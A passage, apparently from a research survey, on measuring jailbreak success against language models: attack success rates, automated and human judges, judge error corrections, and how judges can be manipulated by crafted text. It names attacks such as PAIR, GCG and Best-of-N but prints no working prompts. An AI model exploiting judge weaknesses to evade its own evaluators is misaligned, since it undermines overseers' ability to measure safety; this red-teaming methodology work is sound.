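The 89% is still correct, and an any-of-392 rate is a sensible measure for an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer, because they can change its settings freely and easily generate 392 responses. The one-shot rate is better for someone who copies a template from a website and uses it once. A comparison becomes misleading when a paper uses one of these rates for its own method and the other for a rival method.

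Using the any-of-K rate to measure what an attacker gains also assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful response among the K. This is easy when the failures are refusals, but much harder when the model gives several confident sets of instructions and only one is correct. In that case, the rate overstates what a non-expert would gain.

Some attackers need a prompt to work every time, for instance in an automated service. The natural measure for them is an all-of-k rate, which replaces the maximum in the any-of-K formula with a minimum. A prompt that works on 90% of independent attempts will almost certainly work at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of working all ten times.

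Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, use a rule of this kind, counting a prompt as successful only if all k evaluations return a harmful verdict. Raising k from one to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in their tests, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. They present this as evidence that many jailbreak prompts are unreliable. But the drop disappeared when they switched off the randomness in the judge, so it seems to reflect inconsistent verdicts from the judge more than unreliable prompts.

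A developer looking for weaknesses may not need any of these rates, since a single verified harmful response proves that a weakness exists. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that none exists. If all 392 independent responses to a goal were harmless, the chance of a harmful one could still be as high as about 0.8% per response, at the 95% confidence level.

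## How are responses judged and harm scored?

To calculate any of these rates, a person or program must first label each response a success or a failure. Researchers' judges range from lists of refusal phrases to groups of paid human labellers. They differ in accuracy and in what counts as a success.

### Phrase lists, filters and classifiers

The simplest judge is a list of phrases that models use when they refuse. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, an attack succeeds if the response contains none of them. The check takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same response, but it doesn't assess what the model wrote instead of refusing. When they translated goals into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, Vicuna often just translated the request back into English, and the phrase list counted that as a success. The list can also count a successful attack as a failure,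 because a model that apologises and then gives the harmful answer has still used a listed phrase.

Moderation filters, which companies use to screen text for hate, violence and similar content, check what a response contains. But Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. For example, instructions for making a poison may be worded like an ordinary recipe.

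A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained on labelled responses. HarmBench's classifier, built from Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, and predicts whether the response is an example of that behaviour. It can therefore reject a toxic response that is off topic. Anyone can run the same classifier themselves and get the same results, whereas a company can change a model served through its API at any time. GPTFuzz's RoBERTa judge is a smaller classifier of the same kind. The main weakness of these classifiers is that they may perform poorly on kinds of response that were rare in their training data.

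### Language models with written instructions

Many recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the judge and give it the goal, the response and a rubric (written judging instructions). The rubric largely determines what the judge measures. JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defences, uses a rubric that produces a single yes-or-no verdict. *JailbreakRadar* requires the response to add something beyond the prompt, stay relevant to the goal, and give some of the requested information or at least express willingness to. An incomplete or fictionalised answer can pass under these conditions.

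Other rubrics use a scale. PAIR's ten-point scale measures how far a response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. A scale from 1 to 5 is also common. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts only a 5 as a success, as Wen and colleagues do for JailbreakSkill.

Some newer judges score responses in steps. JADES splits the goal into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, while JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of the response and then judges only those. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a rubric that separately records refusal, harmful help, incoherence and the judge's uncertainty. A response that refuses and then gives harmful help counts as harmful, but the rubric still records the refusal.

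### Panels and people

Several verdicts can also be combined by majority vote. This corrects random mistakes much better than consistent ones, as a test in *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper compared judges with human labels using F1, a measure that falls when a judge misses successful attacks or accepts failed ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 65% over ten runs, and a majority vote raised this to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72%, and voting lowered it to 65%. The F1 of gpt-oss-120b had a standard deviation of 34 points across runs, so voting could remove a lot of inconsistency. Gemini's standard deviation was only about 2 points, so most of its mistakes were probably the same each time.

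A panel of models from different companies, like AutoRISE's, can help with such mistakes, but a majority verdict hides disagreement among the judges. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), agreement among three automated judges had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human labels are the usual standard for checking all these judges, but the labellers also need a definition of success. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the labelling rule counted a response as harmful even if it gave only part of the requested content or a degraded version of it. The labellers were still unsure about 37 of 500 responses.

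Cost is a bigger obstacle to human labelling. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. At that price, labelling the 50,000 responses from one of GPTFuzz's multi-goal runs would cost about $92,000.

### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues needed those labels to test StrongREJECT, their own automated judge. It has a language model decide three things about a response: whether it refuses (r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is:

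score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

The second part is the average of the two ratings after rescaling each from 1–5 to 0–1. A response that doesn't refuse and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8, or 0.625. A refusal always scores 0, and so does a non-refusal that gets the lowest rating on both scales, such as a nonsensical answer.

Under the StrongREJECT formula, a response that refuses and then helps scores 0 if the judge marks it as a refusal. Because the formula averages the ratings for specificity and convincingness, a very specific but completely unconvincing answer scores 0.5. A detailed, confident answer can score 1 even if it is false. The StrongREJECT software library offers a variant that also rates accuracy, but the user has to supply a correct answer to each goal.

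To validate the judge, Souly and colleagues used 60 goals, 17 jailbreak methods and four target models. One target was Dolphin, which its developers had trained to drop its safety behaviour. The researchers included it to make sure the test had some harmful answers, because few of the attacks worked on the other three models. Five labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 for how fully jailbroken it was, and the researchers took the median rating and rescaled it to 0–1.

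| Judge | Average bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses that people scored above 0 | Agreement with people on the ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 Judge, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge, scale of 1 to 10 | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
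| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The last column shows the rank correlation with the human ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The phrase list tended to put the attacks in the wrong order, so it would be a poor guide even to which attack was best.

The average error over all responses is a limited measure of a judge's accuracy, because people had scored about three quarters of the responses 0. That share follows from StrongREJECT's two error figures and the average score of 0.04 it gave those responses. A judge that gave every response a 0 would have had an average error of roughly 0.2, about the same as PAIR's judge. On the remaining quarter, StrongREJECT was only slightly more accurate than the GPT-4 Judge, so most of its advantage comes from recognising harmless responses,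 which HarmBench's classifier does almost as well.

Gautam and colleagues had less success with the StrongREJECT rubric. When their panel of three models used it unchanged, people agreed with an average of only 67% of the panel's "harmful" verdicts across three datasets. They say the rubric conflated engaging with a topic and giving harmful help. A new rubric, which looks for actionable instructions or other real help with wrongdoing, raised agreement to 91%, but the panel caught 86% of harmful responses, down from 91%. Souly and colleagues had tested StrongREJECT on their own goals, using labels collected for that test. A judge can do well in such a test and still do poorly on other requests or under another definition of harm.

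### Averages and cut-offs

Researchers can report scores between 0 and 1 as an average, as Souly and colleagues do, or count every score above a cut-off as a success. Nguyen and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5. StrongREJECT scores for single responses are multiples of 0.125, so the 0.625 in the example is the lowest score that counts as a success.

Averaging scores and applying a cut-off can lead to different conclusions. Suppose one attack scores 1, 0, 0 and 0 on four goals, and another scores 0.25 on all four. Both average 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first has a success rate of 25% and the second 0%. With a cut-off of 0.2, the rates are 25% and 100%. Low cut-offs are used in practice. For example, Mu applies JADES with its published cut-off of 0.25, though on JADES's own scale.

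Two attacks can rank differently depending on whether their scores are averaged or counted against a cut-off. An attack that scores 0.625 on each of four goals has a 100% success rate at a cut-off of 0.5, while one that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 has a 75% success rate but a higher average (0.75 to 0.625). The average is the better measure when a partial answer's value is proportional to its score, but often it isn't, since four answers that are each a quarter complete may be useless to someone who needs one complete answer. A cut-off treats a barely adequate answer and an excellent one as equal. Publishing the distribution of scores would let readers apply either method.

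An average score also doesn't show how many attempts it covers. When Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, the best single method averaged about 0.74 on each model. Choosing the best jailbreak separately for each goal raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. This second average is the any-of-K rate calculated with scores instead of successes.

### Willing but less able

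Souly and colleagues use the term "empty jailbreaks" for attacks that get past a refusal without producing anything useful. Their main example is translating requests into Scots Gaelic, which an earlier paper reported had a 43% success rate on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tests the hypothesis that jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer harmful requests. Lost ability is hard to distinguish from remaining reluctance in a safety-trained model, so the paper reports two experiments in which reluctance should play no part. The first used 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The second applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and gave them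 to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

The experiments provide good evidence that many jailbreaks make answers worse, since neither Dolphin nor a model answering harmless questions is likely to withhold information. The link with willingness is less certain, because Souly and colleagues measured willingness by the absence of refusal phrases. If a disguised prompt confuses the model into replying with nonsense, the reply counts as willing because it contains no refusal phrase. Some of the trade-off between willingness and ability could come from this way of measuring willingness.

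Attacks also don't always cause this damage. PAIR and another method that uses a language model to write persuasive prompts were among the most effective attacks by StrongREJECT's own score, and both produce ordinary readable text. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a more capable model might well decode a disguised request with less damage.

### Compliance, correctness and usefulness

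A harm score can combine at least four things: whether the model complied, whether the answer is correct and useful, how severe the potential harm is, and how likely harm is to follow. For example, a model that confidently gives someone the wrong steps for opening a lock has complied, but the answer is useless, the potential harm is small, and a burglary is no more likely than before. StrongREJECT measures compliance and apparent usefulness. PAIR's scale of rule-breaking could also reflect severity, so a vague answer about explosives might score higher than a detailed one about shoplifting.

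Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that judges count many hallucinations as jailbreaks. They describe answers that oppose the harmful request, drift off the subject, get the facts wrong or make no sense. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, puts a response through up to three stages:

1. HarmBench's classifier decides whether the response looks harmful. If so, a language model without safety training reasons through the case and can overrule it.
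2. Further checks look for incoherent or repetitive text and for missing details from the request.
3. Depending on the subject, the system runs code in an isolated environment, compares facts with reference answers from experts, or measures toxicity.

In one example, the answer to a question about an explosives procedure is a specific number. One model gave a vague response with no number, and another gave a wrong number. A phrase list accepted both responses. BabyBLUE's first stage rejected the vague response, but rejecting the wrong one required an expert's reference answer. Without a reference answer, the system relies on the judge model's knowledge, which may also be wrong.

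BabyBLUE's later stages mostly remove successes that the first stage accepted, so its success rate will generally be lower than that of HarmBench's classifier alone, and it can't recover harmful answers that the classifier missed. The approach is based on the assumption that answers are dangerous only if they work, which is suitable for measuring what an attacker gains. But a developer who wants to know whether the safety training worked should still count a wrong answer as a failure, and wrong instructions for handling dangerous materials can injure the person who follows them.

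*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of standards for judging responses. At one end, any non-refusal is a policy failure, even if the answer is wrong. At the other, a success must be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. The paper adopts the second standard to supplement refusal checks rather than replace them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between violating a safeguard and giving an informative, reliable answer. To apply this distinction, a judge must assess the two separately, which is hard when checking reliability takes expert knowledge.

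### Severity and likelihood

Even a correct and complete answer may concern a minor offence, or a plan that hardly anyone could carry out. Gautam and colleagues' panel records severity from 0 to 5 alongside its yes-or-no verdict, but the success rate uses only the verdict. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with the severity of its consequences, so an attack success rate doesn't measure risk by that definition.

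Chen, Tam and colleagues propose a measure that comes closer:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the response

A language model rates each request from 1 to 5 for severity and for execution cost, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. People check a sample of the cost ratings. The method doesn't estimate the probability directly, but assumes that a higher execution cost means a lower probability.

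Using these ratings, Chen, Tam and colleagues found that models more readily answer harmful requests that are easy to carry out. On one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, 34% of medium-severity requests at the easiest level succeeded, about 7% at the next level and 1% or fewer at the harder ones. An overall success rate would hide this pattern. But the severity scale has only five or six levels, and the requests that were easier to carry out may also have been milder or more ambiguous than harder ones with the same severity rating.

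Combining the ratings into a single number requires stronger assumptions. Suppose request A has severity 5 and cost 3, and request B has severity 2 and cost 1. If the probability is 1 divided by the cost, the expected harm is 1.67 for A and 2 for B. If the probability instead falls in equal steps from 1 at cost 1 to 0.2 at cost 5, the expected harm is 3 for A and still 2 for B. Probability falls with cost under both rules, but the rankings are opposite. Multiplying by the severity rating also assumes that a catastrophe, rated 5, is only five times as bad as a minor harm, rated 1.

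The ratings also describe the request rather than the response. The formula's probability is supposed to depend on what the model said, but a vague answer and a complete one to the same request get the same severity and execution cost. Execution cost also doesn't show how much the model helped, since the user might have found the same instructions elsewhere. Estimating that would require comparing what people can do with and without the model's answer.

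## How far can judge errors change a result?

Suppose an attack produces one response for each of 100 goals, and 50 of the responses are real successes. A judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 76% accepts 38 of the 50 successes. If its false positive rate (FPR) is 16%, it also accepts 8 of the 50 failures. The reported success rate is then 46%, four percentage points below the true rate.

The general formula adds up the same two groups. If *a* is the true success rate, then

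expected ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. The first system is the one just described. On the second system's responses, the same judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so it accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 15 of the 50 failures, for a measured success rate of 60%. The second system appears 14 percentage points more vulnerable, although both have a true rate of 50%. The judge correctly labels 80 of the 100 responses from each system, so a check of its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

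Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely. Their judges often mistook these safe responses for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Haiku therefore looks safer under the first judge, and Sonnet under the second.

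Judge errors can also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a panel of three automated judges with human labels on 600 responses. The panel agreed with the human labels on 89% of responses and had an FPR of 2.3%, but it missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. If half of the attacks succeeded in both subjects, the panel's measured success rates would be roughly 34% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity.

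A judge's errors can raise or lower a result, depending on the true success rate. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPTFuzz's judge had a true positive rate of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. With those rates, a true success rate of 2% would appear as 4.5%, and most of the reported successes would be false. A true success rate of 90% would appear as 85%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is just over 31%.

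A judge with the same error rates on two systems will rank them correctly on average, but the measured gap between them will shrink to the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so TPR − FPR was about 0.46. With those error rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 9, and a perfectly safe system would appear to give hazardous responses about 38% of the time. The benchmark's developers warn against treating its rates as precise estimates and instead grade each system against a fixed reference. This removes some of the error the systems share, but not errors specific to one of them.

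### Correcting a reported rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives a correction:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In the earlier example, the estimator gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%, for the first system and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), also 50%, for the second.

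The correction needs the right error rates for each system. Suppose the researchers had pooled the labelled responses from both systems and estimated a single TPR of 83% and a single FPR of 23%. The corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, so the correction would widen a false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that error rates measured on one model can be reused on another only if the judge behaves the same way on both.

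Error rates are uncertain even when measured on the right system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from human-labelled responses and giving a confidence interval for the corrected rate, which can be wide. If people label 100 responses as failures and the judge counts five of them as successes, the true FPR could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. With a reported ASR of 12% and a TPR of 90%, the corrected rate could then be between about 1% and 11%, before allowing for other uncertainty.

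The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. If they are 55% and 45%, for example, dividing by the difference turns a 3-point chance error in the measured ASR into a 30-point error in the corrected ASR. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about success and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states the correction only for judges whose TPR is higher than their FPR.

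Correcting for judge errors can also give a negative success rate, which is impossible. This happens if the reported ASR is 1% and the judge's assumed FPR is 2.7%. The judge may have made unusually few false positives by chance, or the assumed FPR may be too high for these responses.

A measured rate of zero is a particular problem, because a judge that misses every success will give a rate of zero whatever the true rate is. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes small grading models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that undercounted successful jailbreaks. On one set of responses, a grader gave a rate of 0.0% where people and larger judges found substantial compliance. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer-transaction agents, concludes that a zero from a judge like this puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

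Another method avoids estimating TPR and FPR. Researchers label a random sample of the responses by hand, take the success rate from those labels, and add the judge's rate on all responses minus its rate on the sample. For example, if people count 20% of the sample as successful attacks, while the judge counts 26% of the sample and 30% of all responses, the simplest version gives 20 + (30 − 26), or 24%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* covers a refined version, PPI++, which calculates how much weight to give the adjustment. The method works even when the judge's error rates differ between systems, but each system then needs its own labelled sample.

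### False successes over many attempts

These corrections work for one-shot rates. For an any-of-K rate, a single false positive among K responses is enough to count the goal as broken. If every response is harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − FPR)^K

If a judge has an FPR of 2.7% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 2.7% for one response, 75% for 50 responses and 91% for the 90 responses that PAIR allows. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an FPR of 1% produces false successes on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts. A judge that seems accurate on single responses can therefore produce a high ASR for an attack that never works.

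An any-of-K rate is much more sensitive to false positives than to false negatives when K is large. If a judge misses 24% of real successes and an attack produces three successes for the same goal, the judge will miss all three only about 1% of the time, again assuming independence.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because responses to the same goal often resemble each other. Suppose a judge accepts every harmless response to 2.7% of the goals and no harmless response to the rest. Its FPR is still 2.7%, but its false any-of-50 rate is 2.7% instead of 75%. Most judges probably fall between these extremes.

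Error rates also depend on the kind of response, as PAIR's failure on every goal with Claude 2.1 suggested. In another example, GPTFuzz started from the 47 unsuccessful seeds on Llama-2 and never broke 25 of the goals. Its judge rejected all 12,500 responses to those goals. If its errors were independent and its FPR was 2.7%, the judge would have been expected to accept about 340 of them by mistake.

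A search can increase judge errors because it moves towards the borderline answers that judges often get wrong. In GPTFuzz, a template that produces a false success also joins the pool, and templates derived from it may produce more false successes. Attacks with gibberish suffixes may also produce more strange output than attacks in ordinary language. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one judge that accepted responses containing only technical markers, until the researchers filtered them out.

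To correct an any-of-K rate, researchers need to know how often the whole procedure wrongly counts a goal as broken. The judge's error rate on randomly chosen single responses doesn't measure this.

### Eight attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 goals from AdvBench, and applied three judges to the responses:

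- a list of refusal phrases;
- a fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses;
- Qwen3-30B, a language model that follows StrongREJECT's instructions.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
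| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Each figure is an average over the three models. Translation has the highest success rate with the first two judges and the lowest with the third. Persuasive prompts rank first with the Qwen3 judge but seventh with the refusal-phrase judge. The choice of judge affects the comparison between models less, since attacks on Vicuna-7B have the highest overall success rate with all three judges.

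Which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. The classifier accepts far more translation attacks than Qwen3 does, but it rejects every DeepInception response, while Qwen3 accepts 37.3% of them. The DeepInception comparison is fairer because each goal had only one response. For translation, a separate scoring model selected one of four responses for the classifier to judge, while the other two judges could accept any of the four.

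Nguyen and colleagues warn that disagreement between judges doesn't show which judge is wrong. The judges may define success differently, or they may share a definition and make different mistakes. Only independent labels for individual responses could settle this. For translation, the researchers reviewed 50 final Vicuna responses and found that 31 only translated the request back, which is some evidence against using refusal phrases to judge success. There is no comparable review of DeepInception.

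The Qwen3 judge also needs checking. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate it on these attacks, and earlier tests of StrongREJECT used a different model. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, then gave that attack the highest success rate. This doesn't prove that the judge was biased, but using a different judge model would make the result more convincing.

Judges also disagree in recent work. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in longer conversations, verdicts from different language-model judges were only moderately correlated. The paper therefore reports results from several judges, which shows how much a conclusion depends on the judge but not which judge is right.

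### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected the human labels needed to look for mistakes. They were concerned that researchers validate judges on one kind of response and then use them on another. They distinguish three such changes:

- *Attack shift*: an attack can make a model's output strange or distorted.
- *Model shift*: a new target model may write differently from the models used to test the judge.
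- *Data shift*: some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others.

The experiments used 100 goals from HarmBench to attack four open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The five attacks were repeated direct requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback to optimise its suffix. Best-of-N tried each goal up to 10,000 times.

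A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 themselves and paid others to label another 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. This included partial answers with serious caveats, and incorrect answers if the model was trying to comply. When the researchers checked 90 paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

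They then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and LlamaGuard-3, on 2,746 of these responses. Human labelers had marked half of them as harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges did little better. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the type of harm.

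Changing the cut-off for success didn't solve the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, Schwinn and colleagues measured how often the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one. Chance would be 50%, and JailJudge did so 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for GCG-REINFORCE.

StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which are usually the easiest to judge, so the result doesn't mean that these judges are wrong about half of all responses. Every harmless response left in the test had misled StrongREJECT, so it is not surprising that many also misled other judges. The test also doesn't measure how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

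It is also unclear how often StrongREJECT was wrong. Of the responses it accepted, Schwinn and colleagues count 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but they give the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. They also report that the lowest harm scores were the most common, so the counts seem more likely to be right. If they are, more than three quarters of the accepted responses were false successes.

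#### Proposed remedies

Schwinn and colleagues propose multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted responses that are really harmful. In one of their comparisons, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest, which suggests that many of its apparent successes were judge errors.

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision removes the false successes from a one-shot rate but doesn't add back the real ones that the judge missed. For an any-of-K rate, it can also overcorrect. Suppose a judge with 30% precision accepts at least one response for 90% of the goals. If each of those goals has one accepted response, about 27% of all goals are really broken. If each has three, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is a real success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so about 59% of all goals are really broken.

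This is why their second proposal is to collect several accepted responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. With several, it is more likely that at least one is a real success, but someone still has to identify it. Collecting more doesn't help if the accepted responses all share the same flaw.

Combining judges was less promising. On some goals, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Schwinn and colleagues built a test set, JudgeStressTest, from 971 responses that at most one judge got right. They also tested a judge that had played no part in choosing the responses, and when the other three were all wrong, it was usually wrong too. A majority vote can't correct these shared errors.

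The paper's other dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 goals on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy on these goals is 70%, up from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Some of that rise could be luck, because the same results were used to choose the goals and to measure accuracy on them. Keeping only easily judged goals also narrows what the benchmark measures, since it leaves out harms that are hard to judge.

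### Text that manipulates a judge

The errors so far are side effects of attacks on the target model, but an attacker can also target the judge directly through the text it reads. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced RobustJudge, a framework for testing this, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They took deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, summarisation and coding, and altered them to win better marks from language-model judges.

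The most effective of 15 methods raised the score of a poor translation about 95% of the time, after adjustment for changes in the translation's quality. Any increase counted, however small. When the judges had to choose between the poor translation and a good reference, they failed to choose the reference about half the time. Results varied considerably with the judge's instructions and underlying model, and reasoning models were not consistently harder to manipulate.

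Li and colleagues also tested eight defences. The defence that blocked the most attacks also disrupted the scoring of ordinary answers. Using another language model to detect manipulation gave the best balance, but it requires an extra model call for each answer.

The judges in these experiments rate quality, not harm, and the attacker writes the answer directly. In a jailbreak test, the attacker writes the prompt and the target model writes the answer, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to attack success rates. But the prompt influences the answer, so a search that rewards high scores could find wording that affects the judge, even if nobody intends it. GCG-REINFORCE seems especially vulnerable because it optimises for a judge's score.

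### Why other tests find high agreement

Several researchers have found much better agreement between judges and people than Schwinn and colleagues did. Mu compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets, using the same language model for the five judges that needed one. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 responses that includes refusals, JADES was right 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The same HarmBench classifier did little better than chance in "A Coin Flip for Safety".

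| Test | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1,540 ChatGPT responses to known templates | GPTFuzz's judge right on 96.2% |
| Mu, JailbreakQR | 400 responses, including refusals | HarmBench's classifier right on 88.3% |
| Mu, JailMeter-Eva | 330 responses without refusals | JADES right on 95.2%, StrongREJECT on 93.0% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 responses, many chosen to balance apparent successes and failures | Panel right on 89.0% |
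| Schwinn and colleagues | 2,746 responses already accepted by StrongREJECT, half of them harmful | Four other judges only slightly better than chance on average |

Plain refusals can raise a judge's overall accuracy even when many of its reported successes are wrong. Suppose a judge sees 1,800 refusals and 200 borderline responses, 100 of which are real successes. It classifies 99% of the refusals correctly but only 55% of the borderline responses, with the same rate for real successes and failures. Its overall accuracy is almost 95%, yet it accepts 55 real successes and 63 false ones, so more than half of its reported successes are wrong.

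But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because JailMeter-Eva contains none and the best judges still did well. JADES and StrongREJECT clearly beat the 78% accuracy a judge would have got by rejecting everything, since only 73 of the 330 responses were successes. The responses also came from a single target model, and the dataset wasn't limited to responses that an automated judge had accepted. Differences between the human labelling rules may matter too.

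A judge can be accurate on a dataset like this and still accept many failed attacks. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of the JailMeter-Eva responses, but only 64.7% of the responses it accepted were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it accepted about 55 real successes and 30 false ones, and missed 18 real ones. It would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the missed successes offset most of the false ones. The same judge could be much further off on an attack with a different mix of errors.

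Agreement between judges and people also varies by target model, which a single average over all target models would hide. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with people was especially low on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard accepted more harmless responses than GPT-4.1-mini did.

Mu's results are good evidence that some judges can classify a mixed set of responses well. Schwinn and colleagues' test is closer to what happens after an automated search, when the final judge sees mainly responses that the search scorer has already accepted. Their results suggest that using a different model as the final judge may remove surprisingly few of the scorer's mistakes. Having people label a random sample of each tool's accepted responses would show how many of its claimed successes are real, and labeling a random sample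 of its rejected responses would show how many successes it missed.

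## How much of the success comes from more attempts and computation?

Even with a perfect judge, an any-of-K rate rises as K grows. If each response to a goal succeeds with probability p, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attacker with a 1% chance of achieving a goal on each attempt has about a 10% chance of achieving it within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100, even if the prompts never improve. To measure what a search method contributes, one has to know how often the same number of attempts would succeed without it.

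### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to a single goal. Across a test set, the overall success rate grows more slowly with additional attempts if some goals are harder than others. Suppose half of the goals have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per goal would succeed on about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall.

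Feng, Liu and colleagues propose a smoother version of this idea. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' chances follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). The expected success rate within N attempts is then

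ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

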